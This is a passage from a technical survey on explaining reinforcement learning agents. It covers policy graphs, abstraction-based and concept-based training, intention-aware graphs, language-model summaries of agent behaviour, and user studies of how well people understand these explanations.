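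STACHE also requires a user to decide what counts as one feature and one unit of change. Elashkin and Grumberg expect the results to be harder to interpret when the features are raw pixels. A search could find that changing a certain pixel alters the action, but the reader would still not know how that pixel relates to the task.

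## Can a policy be trained so that its abstract states are meaningful?

The methods described so far try to explain an agent that has already been trained. A developer who is still building the agent can instead train it so that its states fall into groups that people can understand.

"Meaningful" can refer to two properties of a group of states. The group is consistent if the agent treats all its member states alike. Its meaning is known if a reader can say what the members have in common and sort new states correctly. In the four-item production task, "the agent holds item 2" has a clear meaning but isn't consistent, because the agent makes item 4 in two of those states, item 3 in another and item 1 in the last. A cluster of network activations can be consistent without a known meaning, if the agent does the same thing throughout the cluster but nobody can say what kind of situation it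 is.

### Training on groups instead of states

*ATA* (2025) presents Abstract-Train-Abstract, a method designed for consistency. It trains the agent on abstracted states, then clusters those states so that the agent takes the same action in every state in a cluster. The result is a policy graph of the kind Topin and Veloso introduced.

In *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Min Zhang describes training in which the designer first divides the infinite state space into a finite set of abstract states, and the agent then learns on those. Zhang wanted to make agents easier to verify, which means proving mathematically that they obey certain rules.

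In Mountain Car, a designer might cut the position range into 17 intervals of 0.1 and the velocity range into 14 intervals of 0.01, which gives 238 cells. If the agent observes only which cell the car is in, it has to follow the same rule everywhere in the cell, whereas an ordinary network could push left in one corner and right in another.

The agent can therefore no longer react to small differences, and how much this matters depends on where the borders lie. With a border at zero velocity, the agent can still follow the simple policy of pushing in the direction of movement. If one interval ran from −0.005 to 0.005, the agent would have to treat a car rolling slowly left like one rolling slowly right.

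*ATA* builds on the observation that larger clusters go with higher fidelity. This seems to contradict the usual trade-off, in which more clusters give a more accurate explanation. Larger clusters probably help because, when each cluster has only one action, the explanation is wrong only if it puts a state in the wrong cluster, and large clusters have fewer states near a border.

The method achieved up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier method, with competitive rewards. In a user study, it improved people's accuracy in predicting the agent's actions by 35.7% on average.

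The user result is valuable because few papers on policy graphs include a test with readers. But someone who finds the right cluster can read off its action. Good predictions therefore show that the clusters are consistent and easy to find, but not that people know why the states belong together. Citing a cluster as the reason for an action would also be circular, because each cluster is built to have one action.

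### A clustering module inside the network

A less drastic approach leaves the agent's view of its surroundings unchanged and adds a component that groups states as the agent learns. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, did this for four games from Procgen, a collection that keeps generating new levels. They chose Procgen because it is hard to tell whether the clusters in Zahavy and colleagues' maps of Atari games reflect shared meaning or similar pixels. Atari scenes are fixed, so states with the same meaning also tend to look alike.

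Their module has two parts. A small network turns the activations for each screen into a point on a flat map. For every pair of states $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the similarity of their activations as a share of the total over all pairs, and $q_{ij}$ is the same quantity on the map. Training reduces

$$-\sum_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log q_{ij},$$

which is smallest when the two sets of similarities match, so neighbours in the network stay neighbours on the map. The second part places eight markers on the map and assigns each state to the nearest one. Its training moves the markers towards the states but does not pull the states towards the markers. The number of the chosen marker then goes to the policy as an additional input.

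The policy still receives the full screen, so it can choose different actions for states in the same cluster, unlike an agent that receives only cells. Over three training runs of each game on the easy setting, its average reward stayed close to that of the same learning algorithm without the module.

Training the module together with the agent helps shape the clusters, and Zhang and colleagues report that it makes them denser, so their presentation of the clusters as something the network forms by itself is only partly right. Still, the clusters reflect more than the pixels of single frames. In FruitBot, where the agent steers through gaps in walls and collects fruit, the chance of changing cluster from one step to the next was 28% in an untrained network and 11% in the trained one. The trained agent therefore stayed in a cluster for about nine steps at a time instead of three or four. In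 Jumper the chance fell from 58% to 22%, but in Ninja it remained at 27%.

Screens in the same cluster also became less alike in their pixels after training. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the clusters group screens by meaning. By itself this is weak evidence, since a random grouping would also put dissimilar screens together.

The map is more stable than earlier t-SNE maps, which changed considerably when the researchers halved the number of states or used a different random seed. The new map stayed the same because the trained network always sends a given screen to the same point. A newly trained agent might still produce different clusters.

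### What viewers thought of the clusters

To check whether the clusters made sense to people, Zhang and colleagues cut recordings of play into clips, sorted the clips by cluster and hired 15 people to watch them. Each person rated two of three games, so each game had ten raters. The raters scored their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
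| The clips in each cluster consistently show the same skill | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| The clips match the description of the skill | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the agent's decisions | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.20 |

The viewers found the clusters coherent, but they did not rate clips from random groups or from another method for comparison. That comparison matters because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for arbitrary directions in a language model as readily as for real neurons. The viewers also received descriptions written by the researchers, so they did not have to work out the meanings themselves. They rated how helpful the skills seemed but did not have to predict anything.

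Some clusters have more than one meaning. In some scenes from one Ninja cluster, the agent walks from the left edge towards a place where it can jump to a higher ledge. In others, there is no higher ledge and the agent crosses the first platform to reach the next one. Zhang and colleagues chose eight clusters so that most would have a single interpretation, but they acknowledge that a few have two.

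A more serious problem is that a description can fit the clips and still be wrong about what puts states into the cluster. In Ninja, the agent has to cross ledges and touch a mushroom at the far right. One cluster is described as the agent moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom. But when Zhang and colleagues looked at consecutive frames, they found that the agent entered this cluster when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode, where the wall was visible but the mushroom was not, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time and stayed in the cluster throughout.

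Jumper provided a similar case. The agent looks for a carrot using a radar that shows its direction and a bar that shows its distance. One cluster is described as containing states in which the agent touches a carrot below it. When the researchers erased the carrot from one of these screens, the module still assigned the screen to that cluster. The assignment therefore probably depends on the radar and the distance bar.

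That test used a single edited image, and following a radar is sensible as long as the radar is right. The researchers worry about cases where an instrument and the scene disagree, such as a self-driving car whose sensors indicate an empty road while its passengers can see pedestrians crossing.

These discoveries are useful to a developer, and the clusters made them easier to find. They also show that clusters can be consistent without their meaning being known. The viewers' average scores were above 4 in both games, even though two of the descriptions named the wrong object.

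### Starting with named concepts

Another way to train a readable agent is to define what its abstract states mean before training. One part of a concept-based agent answers yes-or-no questions about each state, such as "is the paddle above the middle?", and the other part chooses an action from those answers. The questions resemble the predicates that users write for labelled policy graphs, but here the answers are the policy's input rather than a description added later.

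*LICORICE* points out that earlier methods assume a constant supply of labels during training, which places a heavy burden on human annotators and is expensive with automated ones. It therefore trains the agent with labels for only a small set of data.

Somebody also has to choose the concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates this step by treating a set of concepts as a state abstraction. States with the same value for every concept form one abstract state, and a good set of concepts avoids merging states with different consequences.

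In their example, four positions form a ring, and the agent earns 1 for each step it spends at position 1 or 3 and nothing elsewhere. If the agent knows only whether its position is even, it can stay at the odd positions and move away from the even ones, and its expected total is 9.5. If it knows only whether it is at position 3, it has to treat position 1 like positions 2 and 4, so it leaves position 1 when it should stay, and its expected total drops to 9.1. The two concepts are equally easy to understand, but only the first lets the agent distinguish both rewarding positions from the others.

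To measure this in general, Raman and colleagues define the difference between two states as the largest gap between their action values. The error $\varepsilon$ of a set of concepts is the largest difference between any two states that it merges. By Abel and colleagues' bound for approximate abstractions, the best policy for the merged states loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value. As before, this guarantee is rarely informative in practice.

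They also prove that one version of their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), finds the set with the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ for a given number of concepts. This version has to deal with the largest differences first, a requirement they dropped in the experiments as too pessimistic. The proof doesn't cover the version they tested, which minimises the sum of the differences between merged states while trying to separate at least 75% of the pairs that call for different actions.

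The four-item production task shows why dropping the requirement can help. Suppose the agent may use only two of the three available concepts: whether it holds item 2, whether it holds item 3, and whether it holds item 4.

| Concepts used | Largest difference ($\varepsilon$) | Sum of differences | Starting with no items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 | Finishes in four actions |
| Items 2 and 3 | 2 | 8 | Never finishes |
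| Items 2 and 4 | 3 | 10 | Never finishes |

Items 2 and 3 give the smallest $\varepsilon$, but an agent with only those two concepts can't tell whether it holds item 4. If it has one fixed action per group, it makes item 4, sees no change in its concepts and tries to make item 4 again, forever. The 75% requirement would not exclude these two concepts, since they separate 16 of the 20 pairs of states that require different actions.

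Items 3 and 4 produce the four groups a person would choose. Their $\varepsilon$ is higher only because making item 2, which a good agent never does, has different effects in states 0011 and 0111. The sum is less sensitive to a single case like this, so it correctly favours items 3 and 4.

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on CartPole, a grid world called MiniGrid, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. The agent could use a quarter of the available concepts. They compared DRS with choosing concepts at random and with two simple ranking rules. When the answers to the questions were always correct, DRS earned 159% more reward than the best alternative in CartPole, 44% more in insulin dosing, 28% more in MiniGrid and 5% more in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. When a network estimated the answers from images, DRS or a variant that allows for errors matched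 or beat the alternatives in all four tasks tested.

These results only compare sets of concepts, so a set that does better than others can still earn low reward. In CartPole, two concepts could achieve only 38% of the maximum reward. Three concepts with 95% accurate answers reached 77%.

Named concepts also let a person correct the agent while it runs. If the agent wrongly classifies the door as closed, a person can change that answer, which would be impossible with an unnamed cluster. Raman and colleagues simulated such corrections for half of the concepts, using deliberately weakened agents. After the corrections, agents using the concepts chosen by DRS earned 87% more reward than agents using the next best choice of concepts in MiniGrid and 40% more in CartPole, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing.

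They also compared automatic with manual selection on a standard set of bird photographs with 312 concepts. Researchers usually use 112 of these, chosen by hand, and DRS chose the same 112. But a much simpler rule, which picks the concepts whose answers vary most, also chose those 112, so this test is not evidence that DRS is better than that rule.

Even with named concepts, the agent may use information that its concepts don't express. When a network estimated the answers, Raman and colleagues passed its raw scores to the policy without rounding them to yes or no. Two states can both count as "the paddle is above the middle" but have scores of 0.1 and 6, and the policy can treat them differently. A reader who knows only the yes-or-no answers is therefore missing part of the policy's input. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that the policy receives the same input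 for all states with the same answers.

The policies that act on the concepts are also small neural networks, so the inputs have names but how the networks use them to choose actions remains hidden. A policy graph with a node for each combination of concepts could help, but it may be too large to read even though each node has an exact meaning. In 200,000 steps of Pong, the agent encountered 1,951 different combinations.

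### Replacing the network with linear models

In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) also make the step from concepts to actions readable. They replace the network with linear models over concepts, using distillation, which means training a simpler model to copy a complex one. Each linear model gives every concept a weight and adds up the weights of the concepts that are present.

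For Mountain Car, let $c_1$ be 1 if the car is moving left and $c_2$ be 1 if it is on the left slope, and let both be 0 otherwise. A linear model could push left whenever

$$2c_1 + 0c_2 - 1 > 0$$

and push right otherwise. Unlike the label "on the left slope and moving left", the weight of 0 shows that the slope makes no difference. With a linear model there is no need to test which concepts matter, since the weights are the policy.

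A single linear model can't represent a choice that depends on exactly one of two concepts being present, because it can only add their effects. Representing that choice would require an additional concept for the combination, or different linear models for different situations. If two concepts nearly always occur together in the training data, many sets of weights will reproduce the original network's choices equally well. The weights that training produces will correctly describe the new policy, but they may not match what the original network used.

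### Is it still the same agent?

The main objection to this approach is that training a readable agent, or distilling one from a network, produces a new agent. An auditor who has to approve a finished system learns little from an explanation of a different one, even if both earn the same reward. In Mountain Car, for instance, one policy might climb high up the left slope and coast down, while another might climb less high and push all the way down, and both could reach the flag in the same number of steps.

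*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly criticises earlier methods of extracting readable policies because they increase the reward but ignore consistency with the original agent. It adds a measure of fidelity to the training feedback, so that the new policy has to match the original as well as succeed. In the strategy game StarCraft II, this improved both performance and consistency compared with the earlier methods.

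A developer may not need an explanation of the original agent. If a readable agent earns the same reward, the developer can use it instead, and the explanation then describes the agent actually running. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) suggests that practitioners in high-stakes settings may prefer a simpler, readable policy even if it performs somewhat worse. There is some evidence that the loss in performance can be small. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that concept-based agents performed on par with ordinary deep agents. The concepts also exposed a shortcut in Pong, a misleading cue that usually works, and the researchers corrected it.

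This approach suits a developer who can still choose which agent to use, but it doesn't help an auditor or operator who has to deal with an existing one. It also depends on what the concepts can express. The ten predicates Climent and colleagues used to describe CartPole could not express that a leaning pole could be stable. In their case the omission spoiled an explanation, but an agent whose only inputs were those predicates would have had to balance the pole without that information.

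## Do stated purposes or written summaries explain more than the graph?

The labels in a policy graph help a reader recognise a situation, but people rarely explain their actions by describing the situation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine someone asking a cook why there is a pot on the hob. The cook would probably say that the pasta needs boiling water, rather than that the pot was full of water and the hob was free, even if those facts predict when pots go on hobs. The researchers therefore add purposes to a policy graph built from predicates. Other researchers leave out the graph and produce a written account of what the agent does.

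### Adding a purpose to the graph

To build an intention-aware policy graph, someone who knows the task first proposes a desire the agent may have. The desire consists of a set of abstract states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that fulfils it in those states. In Overcooked, the cooking game from the section on labels, the states for the desire to deliver soup are all the nodes in which the player holds soup and faces the serving counter. The action is "interact", which hands over the soup.

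An agent spends little of its time in such nodes, so the method also estimates where it is heading. The intention $I_d(s)$ is the probability, according to the graph, that an agent in node $s$ will go on to fulfil desire $d$:

$$I_d(s) = \begin{cases} P(a_d\mid s) + \sum_{a \neq a_d}\sum_{s'} P(s',a\mid s)\,I_d(s') & \text{if } s \in S_d,\\[4pt] \sum_{a}\sum_{s'} P(s',a\mid s)\,I_d(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

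Here $P(s',a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in node $s$ and arrives in node $s'$. Outside $S_d$, a node's intention is the average of its successors' intentions, weighted by how likely each successor is.

Suppose a half-trained Mountain Car agent sometimes pushes the wrong way on the valley floor, and each episode has a time limit. The desire is to reach the flag, and the agent fulfils it by pushing right when on the right slope and moving fast. The graph might look like this, with invented probabilities.

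| Node | Action (probability) | What follows | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley floor | Push left (0.8) | Left slope | 0.89 |
| | Push right (0.2) | Right slope, slow | |
| Left slope | Push right (1) | Right slope, fast | 1 |
| Right slope, slow | Push left (1) | Valley floor (0.5) or time runs out (0.5) | 0.44 |
| Right slope, fast | Push right (1) | Flag | 1 |

The algorithm works backwards from the flag. "Right slope, fast" has an intention of 1 and passes all of it to "left slope", which always leads there. "Left slope" passes 0.8 to "valley floor", which passes half of that, 0.4, to "right slope, slow". "Valley floor" sometimes leads to "right slope, slow", so it gets back 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and passes half of that on again. The additions shrink each time, and the algorithm stops when they fall below a cut-off, usually 0.0001.

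To keep users from reading too much into a low probability, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues set a commitment threshold $C$ and disregard any intention whose probability is below it. With $C = 0.5$, the car counts as intending to reach the flag except when it is moving slowly on the right slope. With $C = 0.9$, it counts as having that intention only when it is on the left slope or moving fast on the right slope.

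The program can then use the graph to answer three kinds of question. To show *what* the agent intends to do on the valley floor, it lists every desire above the threshold, in this case reaching the flag (0.89). To show *how* the agent intends to do it, the program repeatedly picks the next node with the highest intention, which gives the plan "push left, then push right from the left slope, then keep pushing right". Another version samples possible futures, including ones in which the plan fails.

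To say *why* the agent takes an action, the program calculates how much the action is expected to raise the intention:

$$\Delta_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,I_d(s') - I_d(s).$$

For pushing left on the valley floor, this difference is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. For pushing right, it is 0.44 − 0.89, or about −0.44 when calculated from the unrounded values. The car pushes left because doing so raises its chance of reaching the flag. This explains why driving away from the flag is a good idea, which labels and feature conditions could not explain.

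### When the agent makes no mistakes

Unfortunately, the answer depends on the agent sometimes getting it wrong. If the car always pushed left on the valley floor, its intention would be 1 both before and after the push, an increase of 0. The same thing happens in general. Outside $S_d$, a node's intention is already the average over whatever the agent does next, so

$$\sum_a P(a\mid s)\,\Delta_d(s,a) = 0.$$

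An action scores above zero only if the agent sometimes takes a worse action in the same node. If the agent always takes the same action there, that action scores zero, however important it is.

One of the published answers seems to show this effect. An Overcooked agent holds a dish and faces a pot of finished soup, and its intention to deliver soup is 0.82. Its plan to take the soup, move right, move down and hand it over is sensible. But the program's answer to why the agent takes the soup is that doing so has a 0.99 probability of an expected increase in intention of 0.01. Nobody can deliver soup without picking it up, so the tiny increase probably means only that this agent nearly always picks it up.

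Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can't properly answer "why not" questions, because the recordings may contain few or no examples of what happens when the agent acts differently. Forcing the agent to take other actions, as Liu and colleagues do, would provide some examples.

### How much of the behaviour has a purpose?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure two things. Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in nodes where at least one intention reaches the threshold. Reliability is the average intention in those nodes, weighted by the time spent in each. For a single desire,

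$$\text{interpretability} = \sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C} P(s), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C} P(s)\,I_d(s)}{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C} P(s)}.$$

If the car spends 40% of its time on the valley floor, 30% on the left slope, 10% moving slowly on the right slope and 20% moving fast on it, a threshold of 0.5 gives an interpretability of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers interpretability to 0.5 and raises reliability to 1.

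The interpretability and reliability metrics measure less than their names suggest. Interpretability measures only how often some desire on the list is likely to come true, and no reader takes part in measuring it. Reliability is calculated from the same graph that produced the intentions, so it inherits that graph's errors, including any that come from averaging over dissimilar states within a node, as in the three-node graph of the four-item production task.

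The researchers recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps for each Overcooked agent and tested desires to deliver soup, to start filling an empty pot and to add onions to a pot already in use. The best results came from an agent in a kitchen where the two players have to pass items over a counter. With a threshold of 0.5, this agent had an intention 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. None of the desires applied to its partner, because the partner could reach neither the pots nor the serving counter. In a small shared kitchen, the agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only about 15% of the time and seemed idle for the rest.

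Low scores can also be useful. In a kitchen with two separate halves, one agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the desires. Its team still earned points because the partner did all the work, so the team's score did not show that this agent had learned almost nothing.

Plotting the intentions over a single run can also show where to look for faults. In one run, an agent had no intention for about 80 steps while both pots were full of soup and it waited for a plate that its partner did not pass. Later it stood next to the serving counter with soup in hand and a high intention to deliver it, but kept trying to pick up an onion instead. The researchers suggest that it had learned to keep the shared counter clear and had never encountered onions there while holding soup. They did not test this, but a developer could easily do so by removing the onions.

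In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about twenty seconds each. They could attribute an intention to the car 75.7% of the time, with a reliability of 92.0%. Much of this came from the desire to keep to the lane, which is very easy to fulfil. Going straight, accelerating and braking all fulfil it once the car is moving forward, aligned with its lane and not about to turn.

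The method did worse in a scene where another vehicle cut in and the car braked almost to a halt. According to the graph, the car intended to change to the lane on its right. The program's best explanation for the braking was a 0.2 probability that braking would increase the intention to move *left* by 0.008. Montese and colleagues think the car was probably avoiding a collision, but avoiding collisions was not on their list of desires. In the same scene, part of a lane divider was missing from the map, so the intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre.

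### Reading purposes into behaviour

People supply the list of desires, and they readily see purposes in moving objects. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say their method uses this habit while checking it against data, and they warn that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous. The graph does show some mistakes, such as when an agent never takes the action it supposedly desires.

The check establishes only that an outcome is likely, which can be true without anyone wanting it. A ball on a slope would have an intention of 1 to reach the bottom. In the small shared kitchen, even an agent that acted at random had high reliability, because random moves from a few positions eventually fulfilled a desire. It spent less than 0.1% of its time in those positions, so its low interpretability revealed that it wasn't pursuing the desire. The ball, however, would score 1 on both reliability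 and interpretability.

The numbers also can't be used to distinguish ends from means. Suppose the car's hypothesized desire is to climb the left slope, and we count it as fulfilled when the car pushes right from there. The intention is again 0.89 on the valley floor, 1 on the left slope and 0.44 on the slow right slope, because every route to the flag passes over the left slope. We treat the flag as the goal and the slope as a means because we know what the reward is for.

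This may not matter to an operator. The graph is good at forecasts like "the car will probably reach the flag by way of the left slope", which are useful whatever the agent's goal is. But an auditor can't use the same numbers to determine whether the agent would still head for the flag if the hill changed shape.

### A summary written by a language model

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to describe the agent's behaviour from the recordings, without asking anyone to guess the agent's desires. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to longer recordings.

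The language model cannot read the agent's raw observations, so a program with hand-written rules first puts each observation and action into words. A caption might mention a locked door ahead and a key to the left, followed by the action "move forward". In the simpler tasks, GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, receives captions from 50 episodes and an explanation of the task. If the captions are too long to read at once, it summarises them in parts and then summarises the summaries.

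The model writes a different summary each time, so the program generates several candidates. It converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists, and chooses a candidate at a moderate distance from the average. Candidates close to the average tend to be general, while distant ones contain more specific details. The chosen summary is typical but not necessarily correct, and if most candidates share a mistake, it probably will too.

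The summaries can describe patterns over many steps, which no node label could do. One agent in a grid world of keys and doors could see only the nine squares nearest to it. According to its summary, it followed the wall on its right and turned when it met an obstacle. A reader of a policy graph would have had to piece that pattern together from several nodes.

To check the language model's summaries, the researchers asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of video of each agent and write their own summaries. The researchers broke all the summaries into single claims. A claim scored 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Recall measures how many of the students' claims the model also made, and precision measures how many of the model's claims the students supported. For precision, the students also judged claims they had not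 made themselves.

Across eight agents, average recall was 0.840 and average precision 0.839. Four of the eight scored below 0.8 on at least one measure, with lows of 0.687 for recall and 0.769 for precision, although Admoni and colleagues describe the scores as consistently above 0.8. They also describe invented content as rare. In their example, every expert rejected a claim that one agent often checks for walls in its path and in neighbouring squares.

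The experts could judge whether a claim fitted the video, but not whether it was true of the policy. "Checks for walls" is a claim about what the agent pays attention to, which a video can't show. The agent may in fact respond to walls in neighbouring squares, but testing this would require removing a wall from its input and seeing whether it acts differently, as Atrey and colleagues did with the bricks in Breakout.

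Some summaries also attribute states of mind to agents that have none. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, one agent chose every action at random. According to its summary, the agent tries to make tools "without the necessary resources or understanding of prerequisites" and fails to learn from its mistakes. A reader would picture a slow learner and might recommend more training, but the agent had no strategy to improve. A better summary, of a random agent in the key-and-door task, described the behaviour as unstructured.

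### Preferred, but no more informative

Admoni and colleagues had 192 participants watch an agent for two minutes, then rate both the written summaries and clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Participants rated the summaries higher on all eight questions, including those on clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred them overall.

Participants then received one of the two kinds of explanation and had to say which of three short videos showed the same agent. They did better than chance with either kind, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. For the agent with limited sight, participants who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

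The comments suggest why people liked the text. One participant had noticed the agent turning at odd moments and wrote that the summary "explains why". Yet the language model had received only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. It had no access to the policy and did not test how the agent would respond to a change. Any reason in the summary is the model's own inference from the record and its general knowledge. Such an inference can be right. For example, according to the summary of the agent with limited sight, its decisions depended heavily on what was close by, and the researchers had indeed built it that way. But a reader who did not know how an agent was designed could not tell a correct inference from a merely plausible one. A newer language model might invent less, but it would still have only the same record.

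### Text that can fail a test

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use the language model for a much smaller task, turning a question such as "When will you push left?" into a database query. The query retrieves the recorded states in which the agent pushed left, and the system writes the answer from a fixed template. The researchers also tried using three language models to write the answer, but the models left out information and made mistakes.

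Before filling the template, a program divides each feature into levels, such as low, medium and high. It sets the borders between levels using small decision trees that predict the action from that feature. It then clusters the states the query retrieved and keeps the most common combinations of levels in each cluster until they cover a set share of the cluster's states, 70% in the later experiments. The answer lists what these combinations have in common. It joins features with "and" and clusters with "or", much as CAPS does, and can merge neighbouring levels into phrases such as "below medium".

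The text is precise enough for a program to convert it into rules. The program weights each condition towards an action in proportion to how often the agent took that action when the condition held, then picks the action with the highest total. If a state meets no condition, the program uses the nearest one. Terra and colleagues can then compare the rules with the agent's recorded actions and use the rules in place of the agent to control the task. For Mountain Car, the results depended on the number of levels per feature.

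| Levels | Conditions | Actions predicted correctly | Average recall per action | Episode length (% of a failed run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 | 87.9% | 62.7% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 15.7 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| 6 | 21.1 | 90.5% | 91.1% | 81.7% |

Average recall appears to give each of the three actions equal weight, so the low figure for the two-level rules suggests that they often missed an action the agent rarely took. They still reached the flag about as quickly as the five-level rules. The six-level rules imitated the agent almost as well as the five-level rules but took considerably longer to reach the flag. Terra and colleagues argue that an explanation is more trustworthy if following it completes the task. However, as with the Overcooked surrogates, rules can do well at the task without describing the agent accurately.

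In CartPole, explanations with two levels per feature predicted about 73% of actions correctly, but the rules earned only about 17% of the highest score when run. Terra and colleagues attribute the low score to a few wrong moves in critical states. As in Climent and colleagues' CartPole experiment, running the explanation exposed a gap that a reader could easily have missed. In the same comparison, Hayes and Shah's older method gave no explanation for CartPole or Mountain Car because every combination of levels occurred in the recordings for at least one action.

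More precise answers are harder to read: one rule has sixteen conditions joined by "or", though the car mostly needs to push in the direction it is moving. The answers also describe when the agent takes an action but not what happens next, which even an unlabelled graph shows.

Both kinds of text describe recorded behaviour. Terra and colleagues' answers are safer because anyone can check them state by state, but the language model's summaries are easier to read and can capture strategies that take many steps. Unlike ASAP, neither method tests the policy by changing its inputs, so neither can show that a feature in the text is the reason for an action.

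### Graphs of language-model agents

Researchers now also draw graphs from the logs of language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by writing one step at a time. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reduces 3,973 runs of programming agents, averaging 35,664 lines each, to graphs with about 35 nodes, which make it easy to see when an agent repeats the same searches or checks without progress. The nodes stand for actions instead of situations, and *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), which defines these graphs, leaves out the agents' written reasoning because its steps are hard to tell apart. *GraphACM* (2026) is closer to state abstraction, since its nodes combine the agent's surroundings with what it has learned so far. *AutoSpec* (2026) sorts 114,662 actions by eight proof-writing agents into five phases and finds that some agents keep switching between reading and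 drafting while others draft for long stretches. *ATLAS* (2026) also learns models with a limited number of states from such logs. *GUITAR* (2026) builds its graph only from successful runs of agents that operate a computer screen, and uses a model that reads images and text to name the states. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) clusters the steps of agents' runs by the similarity of their text. In its simplest version, a language model names each cluster after reading a small sample of its steps, so the name may fit the sample but not the rest of the cluster.

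## What do people understand when they are given these explanations?

Most researchers who propose a way of explaining agents don't test it on people. In 2022, Milani and colleagues counted 12 user studies in 49 papers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) still complained in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers routinely leave people out of their evaluations or ask them only for opinions.

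A person may also understand an agent in one sense but not in others. For example, a Mountain Car node might be labeled "on the left slope and moving left", and the simple policy there pushes left.

| What the reader can do | A question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Place a situation in the graph | Which node does this scene belong to? |
| Predict the action | What will the car do next? |
| Know the reason | Would it still push left if it were on the right slope and moving left? |
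| Judge whether to rely on the agent | Can we leave the car to the agent from this starting point? |

Someone who wrongly thinks the agent acts because of the slope could still match a scene to the right abstract state and predict the agent's action. Most studies test at least one of these abilities, but few test whether people know why the agent acts or can tell when to rely on the agent.

### One picture and two questions

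McCalmone and colleagues, who developed CAPS, ran the most direct test of policy graphs on readers. They recruited English-speaking workers in North America through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and did not require knowledge of machine learning. Each worker saw one of three hand-picked still pictures from Mountain Car, with the car on the left slope, at the bottom or on the right slope.

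Some workers received a CAPS graph with labels in words. Others received a graph with numbered nodes, made with Topin and Veloso's method, or a graph with an image for each node, made with Zahavy and colleagues' method. A comparison group received no graph.

Workers with a graph first had to say which node matched the picture. The researchers then told them the correct node and asked which action the agent would probably take next. They accepted only workers with long records of approved work, made them spend at least 60 seconds on the first question and 30 on the second, and paid a bonus for correct answers. No worker saw more than one kind of graph.

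| Graph | Responses | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Numbered nodes | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Images | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| Labels in words (CAPS) | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The differences between CAPS and each alternative were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). Workers also took no longer when they had labels to read, spending 114 seconds on average with CAPS, 115 with the images and 130 with the numbered nodes.

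The paper's abstract gives a larger difference, 80% against 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 workers in each group who took the longest. McCalmone and colleagues say that answers improved with time spent, except with the numbered graph, but their table doesn't support this. With the image graph, 10% of the slowest 20 workers got both answers right, compared with 16% of the whole group. With the numbered graph, the slowest 20 chose the right action more often than the whole group did (40% against 28%). CAPS has a large advantage in both comparisons, but the whole-group figures, 70% against 16%, summarize the result better.

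Only one of the 33 workers who saw no graph chose the right action, whereas guessing among three actions would have produced about eleven correct answers. These workers evidently shared a wrong idea, probably that the car should drive straight at the flag. McCalmone and colleagues chose Mountain Car because a good agent's actions can seem wrong to a layperson. With the numbered graph, 28% of workers chose correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The graph may have made them doubt the obvious answer without showing them the right one.

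### Finding the node and reading the action

The study's clearest finding is that readers of an unlabelled graph can't find the current situation in it, so they can't use what it shows about the future. Only one person in 39 found the right numbered node. The images helped a good deal, but more than half of the workers still chose the wrong node.

Another difficulty is that workers who chose the wrong node learned the right one before the second question, and the published percentages measure how they did after that.

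| Graph | Right action after finding the node | Right action after being told the node |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered nodes | 1 of 1 | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Images | 7 of 19 (37%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Labels in words (CAPS) | 32 of 36 (89%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

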